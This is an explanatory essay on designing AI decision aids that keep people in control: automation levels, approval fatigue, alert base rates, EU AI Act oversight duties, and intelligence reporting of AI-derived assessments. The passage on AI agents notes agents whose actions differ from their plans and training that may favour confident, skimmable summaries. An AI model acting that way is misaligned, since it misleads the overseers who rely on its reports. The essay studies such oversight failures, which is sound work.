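# Designing AI decision aids that inform people and keep them in control without slowing decisions

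## What a decision aid shows, how long it takes, and who decides

A decision aid is a system that informs, ranks or recommends, and leaves part of the decision to a person. A simple example is a weather warning, while more elaborate aids search drone footage for an intelligence analyst or estimate which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate. They all take more data than anyone could read and reduce it to something a person can act on. Intelligence services use the term "actionable intelligence" for information that is specific, timely and reliable enough for its reader to act on.

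Designers of decision aids face two linked problems. The first is how much to show, because too much detail overwhelms users and too little leaves them unable to judge the advice. The second is that every human check takes time, but a hurried one may give users no control over the decision.

People checking exam papers graded by AI can have too much to read and still too little information to judge the grades. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of people from psychology and computer science two exercises with 41 student answers each, which an AI system had already graded. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grades against a printed sample solution, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more targeted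 approaches, such as looking for points the AI had awarded without good reason or making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. But these approaches require some idea of where the AI tends to go wrong, which a sheet of answers and points doesn't provide.

One way to manage detail is to present information in layers. Every reader sees the conclusion and its confidence level, and can request the sources and technical detail. This helps only to the extent that readers have time to request them.

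The usual terms for who decides refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. An inattentive supervisor therefore delays the action in the first case and in effect approves it in the second. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without giving anyone the chance to intervene. Researchers on automation also use "out of the loop" more loosely, for someone who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the system is doing, so a person whose approval is required can still be out of the loop in this sense. Human-machine teaming is a broader term for dividing a task between people and machines so that each does part of it and can respond to the other.

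Including a person in a decision does not guarantee that they control it. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively only if all four are met. The person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to see that something is wrong, be fit to act and therefore not exhausted, and want to do the job properly. An approval button provides only the power to change the outcome.

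### Four stages at which a machine can help

A decision aid can automate much of one part of the work and none of another, so a single overall rating of its automation is not very useful. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. In a hospital, a machine can draw attention to abnormal symptoms at the first stage, combine them into a diagnosis at the second, recommend a treatment at the third, and deliver the drug through an automatic pump at the fourth.

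How much the machine does at one stage is largely independent of how much it does at another, so a doctor can choose a treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis. At the choosing stage, the machine may offer several options, pick one and go ahead unless the person objects, or decide alone. In practice, analysing and choosing can be hard to separate. A ranked list is formally an analysis, but a user with ten seconds will probably treat the top line as a recommendation.

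That boundary matters when the machine fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They ranked a condition as more automated if the machine did more within a stage, took over a later stage or covered more stages. They then tested whether that ranking went along with people's performance, using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) to +1 (the orders match).

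More automation went with better results while the automation worked, with an average correlation (tau) of +0.51 over 16 studies. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand again, more automation went with worse results, with an average of −0.34 over nine studies. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther.

The effect was much stronger in six experiments that compared an aid that only analyzed information with one that also chose the action. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure needs some caution because the study-by-study values suggest that only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work. Still, Onnasch and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that people stop keeping up an understanding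 of the situation when the aid chooses the action for them. They found no safe intermediate level of automation, because each increase seemed to add some risk. They recommend that people who may have to take over keep a part in both choosing and acting.

These results may not fully carry over to decision aids in the field. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and none of the experiments trained people on failures beforehand. The analysis also used rankings based on statistical significance, so it shows the direction of an effect better than its size. More important, "failure" in the main result means that the machine stopped, whereas a decision aid more often fails by giving a wrong answer that looks like its right ones. Onnasch and colleagues counted following bad advice as one sign of lost awareness, and the evidence for lost awareness is weaker. The average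 tau was −0.29 over 11 studies, of which five showed a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. The four stages are more reliable for describing what an aid does than for predicting what its users will do.

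### Situation awareness, the irony of automation and approval fatigue

Onnasch and colleagues tried to measure situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. A pilot who no longer knows the aircraft's altitude because the autopilot controls it has lost some of this awareness. People can lose it without being lazy. When automation frees their attention, they sensibly turn to other tasks and then know less about the one they handed over.

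Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her point that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. The person is left with the rare, difficult cases, and routine use gives no practice in them.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way. Agents commonly stop to ask the user's permission, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. After enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This approval fatigue is one cause of overreliance (accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong), which researchers often call automation bias.

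The problem of detail is acute here because, to judge a single request properly, the user would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, what it passed to them and how its plan has changed, all of it arriving faster than anyone can read. So people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are reasonable for someone with work to finish, but they are least reliable when the agent's actions differ from its plan, which is what the user was there to notice.

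Tired users may also affect the AI system itself, because developers often train and evaluate these systems on users' reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their overall case rests on users' own reports and on research into other kinds of automation, and it includes no measured rate of careless approval. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users are asked to authorise actions partway through a plan that is already running. This difference is real, but it does not establish how quickly fatigue sets in or how much practice would help.

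Some of the countermeasures they list are forms of cognitive forcing, which makes users think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Others reduce interruptions by grouping related steps into one review or by having software check whatever needs no judgement. Another is to plant known errors among the agent's outputs and see whether the reviewer catches them. Without a test like this, an organisation can't easily tell a reviewer who agrees with good advice from one who has stopped reading.

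### Why most alerts about rare threats are wrong

Fatigue has an arithmetical cause too. Suppose that 10,000 items come in and 1% of them, 100 items, are real threats. A detector catches 90% of the threats, so it flags 90 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless items, which adds 495 false alarms. The person at the screen gets 585 alerts, of which 90 are right:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

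So about 15% of the alerts are right, even though the detector catches nine threats in ten. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common threats are as well as on the detector. If 10% of the items were real threats, two in three of the same detector's alerts would be right. Developers who test on a sample where threats are more common than in actual use can therefore report a higher figure than users will see.

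Catching more threats would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A detector that missed none would bring it only to 17%, because false alarms would still far outnumber true ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

The detector is still useful. About 1 in 6.5 of the items it flags is a threat, compared with 1 in 100 of all items and only about 1 in 940 of those it doesn't flag. But somebody has to look at 585 alerts, which at two minutes each takes nineteen and a half hours, most of it spent confirming that nothing is wrong. Alert fatigue, which is well known in hospitals, is the habit of ignoring or approving alerts without thought because there are so many and most are unimportant. A user who dismisses every alert from this detector will be right 85% of the time but will miss every threat.

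### When a review is worth its time

Whether a person should check the machine's advice at all is partly a matter of costs. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A review pays when

p·d·L > c·t + (1 − p)·f·B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the advice is wrong | 0.05 |
| d | chance that the reviewer catches the error | 0.6 |
| L | loss avoided by catching it | 1,000 |
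| c | cost of delay per minute | 5 |
| t | minutes the review takes | 2 |
| f | chance that the reviewer rejects sound advice | 0.02 |
| B | value of sound advice | 100 |

The left side is the review's average gain. The advice is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and each catch avoids a loss of 1,000, so the gain is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. The right side is the review's average cost. Two minutes of delay cost 10, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good advice at a cost of 100 each time, which adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9. The review is worthwhile because its gain of 30 exceeds its total cost of 11.9.

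If overreliance cuts the reviewer's chance of catching an error from 0.6 to 0.2, the gain falls to 10 while the cost stays at 11.9. The review is now a net loss, though it looks the same from outside, with the same person spending the same two minutes. With these numbers, review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 24% of errors. Most organisations probably do not know whether their reviewers catch that many, which is a good reason to test them with planted errors.

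Speed and vigilance also trade off. Halving the review to one minute saves 5, but a fall in d of more than 0.1 outweighs that saving. A designer who wants faster decisions should try to shorten the review without lowering d. Showing the reviewer the right few facts is the obvious candidate.

Checking everything is less worthwhile when the aid is more reliable. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, even the attentive reviewer comes out barely ahead, with a gain of 12 against a loss of 11.96. And if Bainbridge is right, d will tend to fall as the machine improves, because the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors. One response is to send a person only the items where an error is likely or would do great harm, though this works only if the system can identify them.

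The model treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but a missile or a deteriorating patient imposes a deadline after which the decision is worthless. It leaves out the skill that a person maintains by doing the work. It also needs a number for L, and people would not agree on one for some losses, such as the killing of a civilian. Law or ethics may require a check regardless of the result.

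### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, currently worded as on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule applies whether or not the second person's check is worth the delay, although EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

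Article 14 requires high-risk systems in general to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness is a modest remedy for someone with 15 seconds per answer. The article sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer has to catch, so an arrangement with d at 0.2 could satisfy much of its wording. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the provider and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

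These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, set these dates, and its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and the regulated products include medical devices, so some hospital decision aids will come under Article 14 in 2028. Military decision aids will not, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence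 or national security purposes.

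## Presenting AI-derived intelligence to officials: a British exercise and an American label

Intelligence agencies had rules on how to describe uncertainty long before they used AI widely. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces the British rules to Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Butler found that several key judgements before the war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. In 2005 the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Its holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which houses the post.

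### Likelihood and confidence

British assessments describe uncertainty in two ways, according to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true or an event will happen. Analytical confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but might give a ceasefire an even chance of lasting a month with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate.

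British analysts express likelihood using the Probability Yardstick, a list of terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s and has used this kind of language in its public updates on the war in Ukraine. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives American analysts a similar list in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

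| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
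| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American lists don't quite match. A 42% chance of a coup is a "realistic possibility" on the British list and "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges also have gaps between them, and none of them includes 50%.

In the 1970s Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages when weather forecasters could, according to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*. PHIA's objection to simply giving a percentage is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so the figure would look more precise than it is.

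That answer fits machine learning less well, because machine-learning systems often output a number. A classifier, which sorts items into categories, might give a video a score of 0.87 for being fake. But the score is a probability only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the videos with that score really are fake. An analyst who turns 0.87 into "highly likely" without checking the calibration is presenting an untested score as a considered judgement.

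For confidence, British analysts choose between high, moderate and low. They consider the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from. PHIA (2025) also asks, in its Common Analytical Standards, that every judgement contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. An invented judgement that follows these rules might read:

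> The group running these accounts is highly likely to publish false polling-station addresses before election day on 6 May. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Three independent sources support it, but the group has changed its plans at short notice before.

Readers will know by election day whether the forecast came true. "Highly likely" means an 80–90% chance, and the confidence rating is in a separate sentence. Directive 203 requires this separation in American reports, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break the rule. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions had shown confusion when assessments put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Analysts also depart from the standard terms. Dhami (2018) found that they use a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, leave out some of the official ones, and may use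 others in a sense that differs from the official definition.

Under the directive's nine tradecraft standards, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, address the customer's needs, argue clearly with the main message first, point out changes from earlier assessments, make accurate judgements, and use visuals where they help. The standard on sources also covers methods, and the qualities to describe include accuracy, completeness, age and possible deception. Analysts could report an AI system's error rate and the age of its data under this standard without a new rule.

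### Sixteen officials and a fictitious classifier

Hughes and colleagues studied whether these habits are enough for AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. They work with CETaS, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. It drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise, a simulation that participants talk through.

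In the exercise, sixteen senior officials from across government discussed a scenario about election security and received assessments attributed to a fictitious but technically plausible machine-learning classifier. The main aim was to find out how much technical detail officials would need before they trusted such assessments in a high-stakes decision.

The officials scrutinised the AI-enriched material much more closely than officials typically scrutinise other intelligence, and all of them were uncomfortable with models whose workings nobody could interpret. They wanted corroboration from interpretable sources and suggested adding context from open and secret reporting.

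The officials also trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. For example, a classifier might detect hundreds of accounts posting the same false message but give little indication of who is behind them. The officials regarded AI-enriched intelligence as a good reason to start an investigation and a guide to what to look for next, but not as sufficient on its own for high-stakes action.

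The officials differed most over technical detail. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past, how its developers had evaluated it and how they had trained it. They led the conversation, and those who knew less were excluded from parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with experts. The participants considered a technical specialist in the room essential.

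These findings are preliminary. Sixteen people discussed one scenario and one imaginary system, which had no track record to examine. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. They also report no comparison group that received the same assessment from a human source, so the extra scrutiny could be a reaction to AI in general or to being in an exercise about AI. The exercise recorded what information officials wanted but did not test whether having it would improve their decisions.

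The demand for corroboration is easier to defend, because the arithmetic of rare threats supports it. Take the detector from the earlier example, with its 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Suppose that a second source, such as a human informant, confirms 60% of the real threats and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. It then confirms 54 real threats and about 25 false ones:

54 ÷ (54 + 25) ≈ 0.68

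With these invented numbers, a confirmed alert is therefore right about two times in three. The calculation works only if the second source makes its mistakes independently of the AI. If the informant's report is a summary of the same AI output, the alert is still right only 15% of the time. Hughes and colleagues warn that agencies may feed one model's output into another, which makes such false corroboration harder to notice.

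Hughes and colleagues also note that corroborating AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI saved. They cite a US estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research, but an agency will produce assessments faster only if checking the results takes less time than the AI saves.

### From many measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts deal with the technical detail before a report reaches an official. They call this three-step process "dimensionality reduction", a term from statistics for describing data with fewer variables.

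Analysts begin with measures of the model's performance, including its error rates, precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall, the share of real cases that the model catches. Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, the score at which the model raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases and usually produces more false alarms. Analysts also look at where the training data came from and the model's provenance, the record of its origin and handling.

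They then reduce all this to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. Consistency is a separate dimension because models tend to deteriorate as the world moves away from their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found such deterioration in 91% of cases.

Finally, analysts combine accuracy and consistency into a single rating of "statistical confidence". They use this rating, along with everything else they know about the subject, to choose the Yardstick term and word the confidence statement. The official doesn't need to see the rating separately.

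The advantage is that officials continue to read reports in a familiar form. One interviewee thought a report had failed if reading it required any skill or interpretation. Recent experience suggests this is a sensible standard for busy politicians. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled to understand key terms, statistics and charts, and scientific advisers elsewhere in Europe had complained of similar problems with their own leaders.

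But "accuracy" needs a careful definition. In everyday statistics it often means the share of all items that a system classifies correctly. The detector above classified 9,495 of its 10,000 items correctly, an accuracy of 95%, even though only 15% of its alerts were right. A detector that never raised an alert would score 99%, because only 1% of the items were threats. An analyst who reduced the measures to this kind of accuracy would rate that useless system higher than the detector above, so for rare threats the rating has to reflect precision and recall.

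The last step risks double counting. Since the statistical confidence rating feeds into both the likelihood term and the confidence statement, an analyst might lower both for the same weakness in the model, changing "highly likely" to "likely" and high confidence to moderate. A clear rule would help, such as having the likelihood reflect how often the model's alerts are right and the confidence reflect how well that rate has been measured.

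### A sample report in three layers

Officials differed so much in what they could use that Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the intelligence in layers. The top layer should always make sense to a reader without technical knowledge, and a technical annex could cover the system's performance and limits.

The following illustration is invented. It adds a middle layer for an adviser who has ten minutes and no training in statistics.

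| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Assessment, for the minister | Several hundred accounts are highly likely to be working together to spread false polling-station addresses before election day on 6 May. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. There is a realistic possibility that a foreign state directs them. We have low confidence in that second judgement. An AI system found the accounts, and a police investigation supports its finding. |
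| 2. Basis, for the minister's adviser | The AI system flagged 600 of the 40,000 accounts it examined. Its accuracy is good and its consistency is fair, so we have moderate statistical confidence in it. Police separately traced 30 of the accounts to one office. We do not know who pays for the office, and evidence of payments would change our view of foreign involvement. |
| 3. Technical annex, on request | Analysts checked 200 of the flagged accounts by hand, and 150 belonged to the network (75%). In tests the system caught 80% of known members. The share of correct flags has fallen from 84% to 75% in four months. The training data is 14 months old. Of the 50 checked accounts that post in languages other than English, 26 belonged to the network. |

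The top layer states the event and its cause separately, with a rating for each. This suits what the officials in the exercise were prepared to believe. It also mentions the corroboration, which they wanted most.

Each stage of summarizing loses information. The second layer reduces the annex to two ratings, and "good accuracy" doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses or show that nearly half of the flags on accounts in other languages were wrong. When accuracy and consistency are combined into one rating, a good system that is getting worse looks the same as a mediocre but stable one, although the first needs retesting and newer data and the second needs more corroboration. Once that rating is merged into the minister's "moderate confidence", the minister can't tell whether the doubt comes from the AI system or the police work.

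Whether these losses matter depends on the decision. A minister who only wants to warn voters about false addresses loses little, because the warning makes sense whichever accounts are guilty. A minister about to ask social media companies to delete all 600 accounts would want to know that about 150 of them probably belong to innocent people, and that speakers of other languages would suffer most. This information is in the annex because it is statistical, but it could change the decision and so belongs at the top. Writers of layered reports should therefore sort information by its consequences as well as its technical difficulty, which requires knowing what the reader is deciding.

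Information that is "available on request" also helps only readers who know what to request. The official who knew little about AI was poorly placed to ask for the precision in other languages. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by recommending basic training for officials and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. They expect that officials may want less assurance as they get used to AI, and that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because overreliance also develops through familiarity. A measured record of the system's performance would be a better reason to drop the briefings than officials' comfort.

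Their other recommendation, which does more for speed, is a formal accreditation programme that would check AI systems against minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, and record their known biases. Each organisation would then approve a system for its own problem. These checks take place before a crisis, so they don't use up decision time, but they can't show that a particular output is right.

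### When a report should mention AI

Hughes and colleagues do not think every report should mention every use of AI. If an analyst used it only to help check a source, mentioning it could burden the reader for no benefit. But if a key judgement depends on AI output, an error in that output could invalidate the whole assessment, so the reader should know. Analysts can therefore ask whether the judgement would still stand if the AI output were wrong. In the sample report, the police traced only 30 accounts, so the judgement of "several hundred" would not stand, and the mention of AI is justified.

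The participants generally agreed that in most cases a final report needs to say only that AI played a part. They reasoned that the analyst remains responsible for evaluating the model and allowing for its limits. Some also worried that details about a tool might lead officials to give it too much weight and disregard other sources. In the exercise, however, knowing that AI was involved led officials to examine the material more closely. Mentioning AI could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the reader and the rest of the report.

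### What this asks of analysts

The proposal moves technical work from officials to analysts, and that work can be difficult. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that some analysts said working alongside certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

Dstl distinguishes between puzzles and mysteries. Where the enemy will attack is a puzzle, since analysts can look for tanks and radio transmissions, and the answer eventually becomes clear. A country's foreign policy in ten years' time is a mystery, because it depends on human behaviour and no available fact would settle it. This distinction limits what a single rating can cover, since measuring a model's accuracy and consistency requires comparing many of its past answers with the truth. That is possible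 for puzzles such as spotting vehicles in photographs, but for mysteries there may be no known answers to compare against. The officials' greater trust in AI for events than for causes roughly matches this distinction.

It is hard to establish whether an AI system helps the analyst. Dstl's researchers tried measuring speed, correctness, speech, heart rate and analysts' own opinions, but found experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, so the samples may be too small for statistically significant results. Dstl accepts that urgent needs sometimes require rougher, faster evaluations.

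Experienced people also tend to decide by intuition rather than in the way a table of ratings suggests. Dstl draws on research into firefighters, surgeons and racing drivers, who recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagine how a possible action would turn out, without listing the options and assigning a probability to each. Dstl considers it easier for now to build AI that supports structured methods than AI that supports this kind of intuition. An analyst whose experience conflicts with a model's output may therefore find it easier to cite the model's score than to explain the doubt, and a report with room only for measured performance would make this worse.

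AI can also narrow what analysts look at. Hughes and colleagues warn against searching the same haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. Precision can't reveal this problem because it covers only what the system flagged, and recall is little better if the test contained only familiar kinds of threat.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

The British proposal relies on an analyst between the model and the official. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and location data, now sends out some products without one. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency presents these products in a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He described them as entirely machine-made, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, and suggested that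 NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation" of the image (working out what is in it) or the dissemination (sending the product out). Software fills in these details for each product. The difference matters to a commander. If a machine only distributed an image that an analyst had interpreted, the main risk is that it went to the wrong person or arrived without context. If a machine interpreted the image, it may have misidentified an object, for example by mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher.

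Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so that they could assess the product and perhaps ask further questions. The label gives them a reason to ask, but it also shows that no analyst at the agency has checked the product, so any human check is left to the reader. The commander gets the intelligence sooner but may have less time, imagery and expertise to check it than the analyst would have had. Whitworth said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

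As he described it publicly, the label includes no error rate, no date for the imagery or the training data, and no indication of whether another source agrees. NGA would not release the template or its full text, so the label may contain more than he mentioned. If it doesn't, a commander learns how the agency made the product but not how far to trust it. Suppose one model is right about ships in open water 98% of the time and another is right about vehicles under trees 60% of the time. Images from both would have the same label. The age of the imagery matters just as much, especially in targeting, because the use of a correctly identified building may have changed since the satellite passed over.

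Researchers could test how the label affects readers by giving two groups the same products, some of them wrong, and showing the label to only one group. The label should count as a success only if it helps readers tell the sound products from the faulty ones. If it just makes them more suspicious of everything, they will catch more errors but also reject more good intelligence. A label that says only "machine-generated" may well have this effect, because it appears on right and wrong products alike. An error rate for the particular task would at least help readers decide which products to check first. Whether more explanation improves their judgement is a separate question.

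### Guidance and legislation since the study

Hughes and colleagues asked PHIA to develop standard terms for the limits of AI-enriched intelligence and to set a threshold for mentioning AI. PHIA's two public documents of March 2025, on uncertainty and on analytical standards, don't mention AI, but they contain rules that analysts could apply to it. Analysts must record any methods they use and may refer to them in the report, and they should consider the age, quality and reliability of their information. But under these documents, at least, the analyst decides whether to tell an official about the AI.

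American guidance has been more specific about AI as a source. In December 2024, ODNI signed a standard on citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. The standard covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports, classification models and generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. In January 2025, ODNI signed a directive on AI itself, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it later amended to reflect new executive orders.

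The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would go further by requiring labels on AI outputs that agencies use in developing intelligence for lethal targeting. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2026. Each label would have to show that AI was involved, which system it was, what task it did and whom to contact with questions about the data or the system's performance. The label would also have to remain visible to anyone who later handled the data on an intelligence community system, so that it would not disappear when one analyst copied another's work. The rule would not cover data that had moved to a separate military system.

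| Information for the reader | NGA label, as Whitworth described it | Label in the Senate bill | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Yes | Yes | Only as part of describing methods |
| Task the AI did | Yes | Yes | Only as part of describing methods |
| Name of the system | Not mentioned | Yes | Only as part of describing methods |
| Person to contact | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Error rate | Not mentioned | No | Partly, under accuracy of sources |
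| Age of data | Not mentioned | No | Yes, where it affects quality |
| Corroboration | Not mentioned | No | Partly, in the grounds for confidence |

The contact is a useful addition because it lets readers ask for the missing facts. It works only if somebody answers before the decision is due, which is doubtful for a target that may move within minutes. If the label included the error rate and the date of the data, readers would not need to call for them.

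Other parts of the bill might eventually produce those facts. One would have the Director of National Intelligence review how agencies use AI in lethal targeting. The resulting report would have to explain whether and how users learn about a tool's limits, including the cutoff date of its training data, the databases it can access and the tasks it is approved for. Another would order a study of whether agencies should mark all information that AI has generated or materially changed, and how to preserve the marks. In its August report, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the bill pass. The House intelligence committee had passed its own version in July, which provides for a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT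 featured in House intel bill* (2026).

The Senate bill would also write the standards of Directive 203 into law for reports that draw on several types of intelligence. Such reports would need a separate section on their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, and on any change from earlier judgements, which amounts to a compulsory second layer. Reports of fewer than 300 words and reports for the President's Daily Brief would not need this section.

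## How much detail to show: experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles

Armed forces hope to have one person supervise several unmanned vehicles, with software suggesting which to send and by what route. The supervisor has to accept or reject each suggestion while watching everything else, so the job is a good test of how much a decision aid should show.

Many of these experiments are based on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen, Katelyn Procci and colleagues, divides what a display can show into three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The examples adapt messages from a 2016 experiment described in Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

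| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is doing or proposes | Send Hawk, a drone, and Panther, a ground vehicle, to look for the man. |
| 2 | Why | Hawk is the fastest drone, and Panther can avoid pedestrians. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Hawk should arrive first. The length of the search is uncertain, and the plan assumes a quick one. |

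A display doesn't need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggested that someone in a hurry may need only the proposal and its expected outcome, without the reasons. Three years later Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this.

The model is meant to help people accept the aid's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, not to make them trust the aid more. If the aid is unreliable, a good display should lower their trust. An experiment therefore has to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

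### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, did measure both. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, the aid recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The plainest showed only the plans. The next added the reasons, as text and as a wheel-shaped chart with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainty, with faded wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

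In three of the eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report. The students received this information in separate messages, mixed in with irrelevant ones, so they could catch the error.

| | Plans only | Plus reasons | Plus reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 55% | 67% | 81% |
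| Chose the right plan overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays, and the rates for the plain display follow from the reported gains. The bottom row combines the acceptance and rejection rates, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones. A student who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, only slightly less often than students with the plain display.

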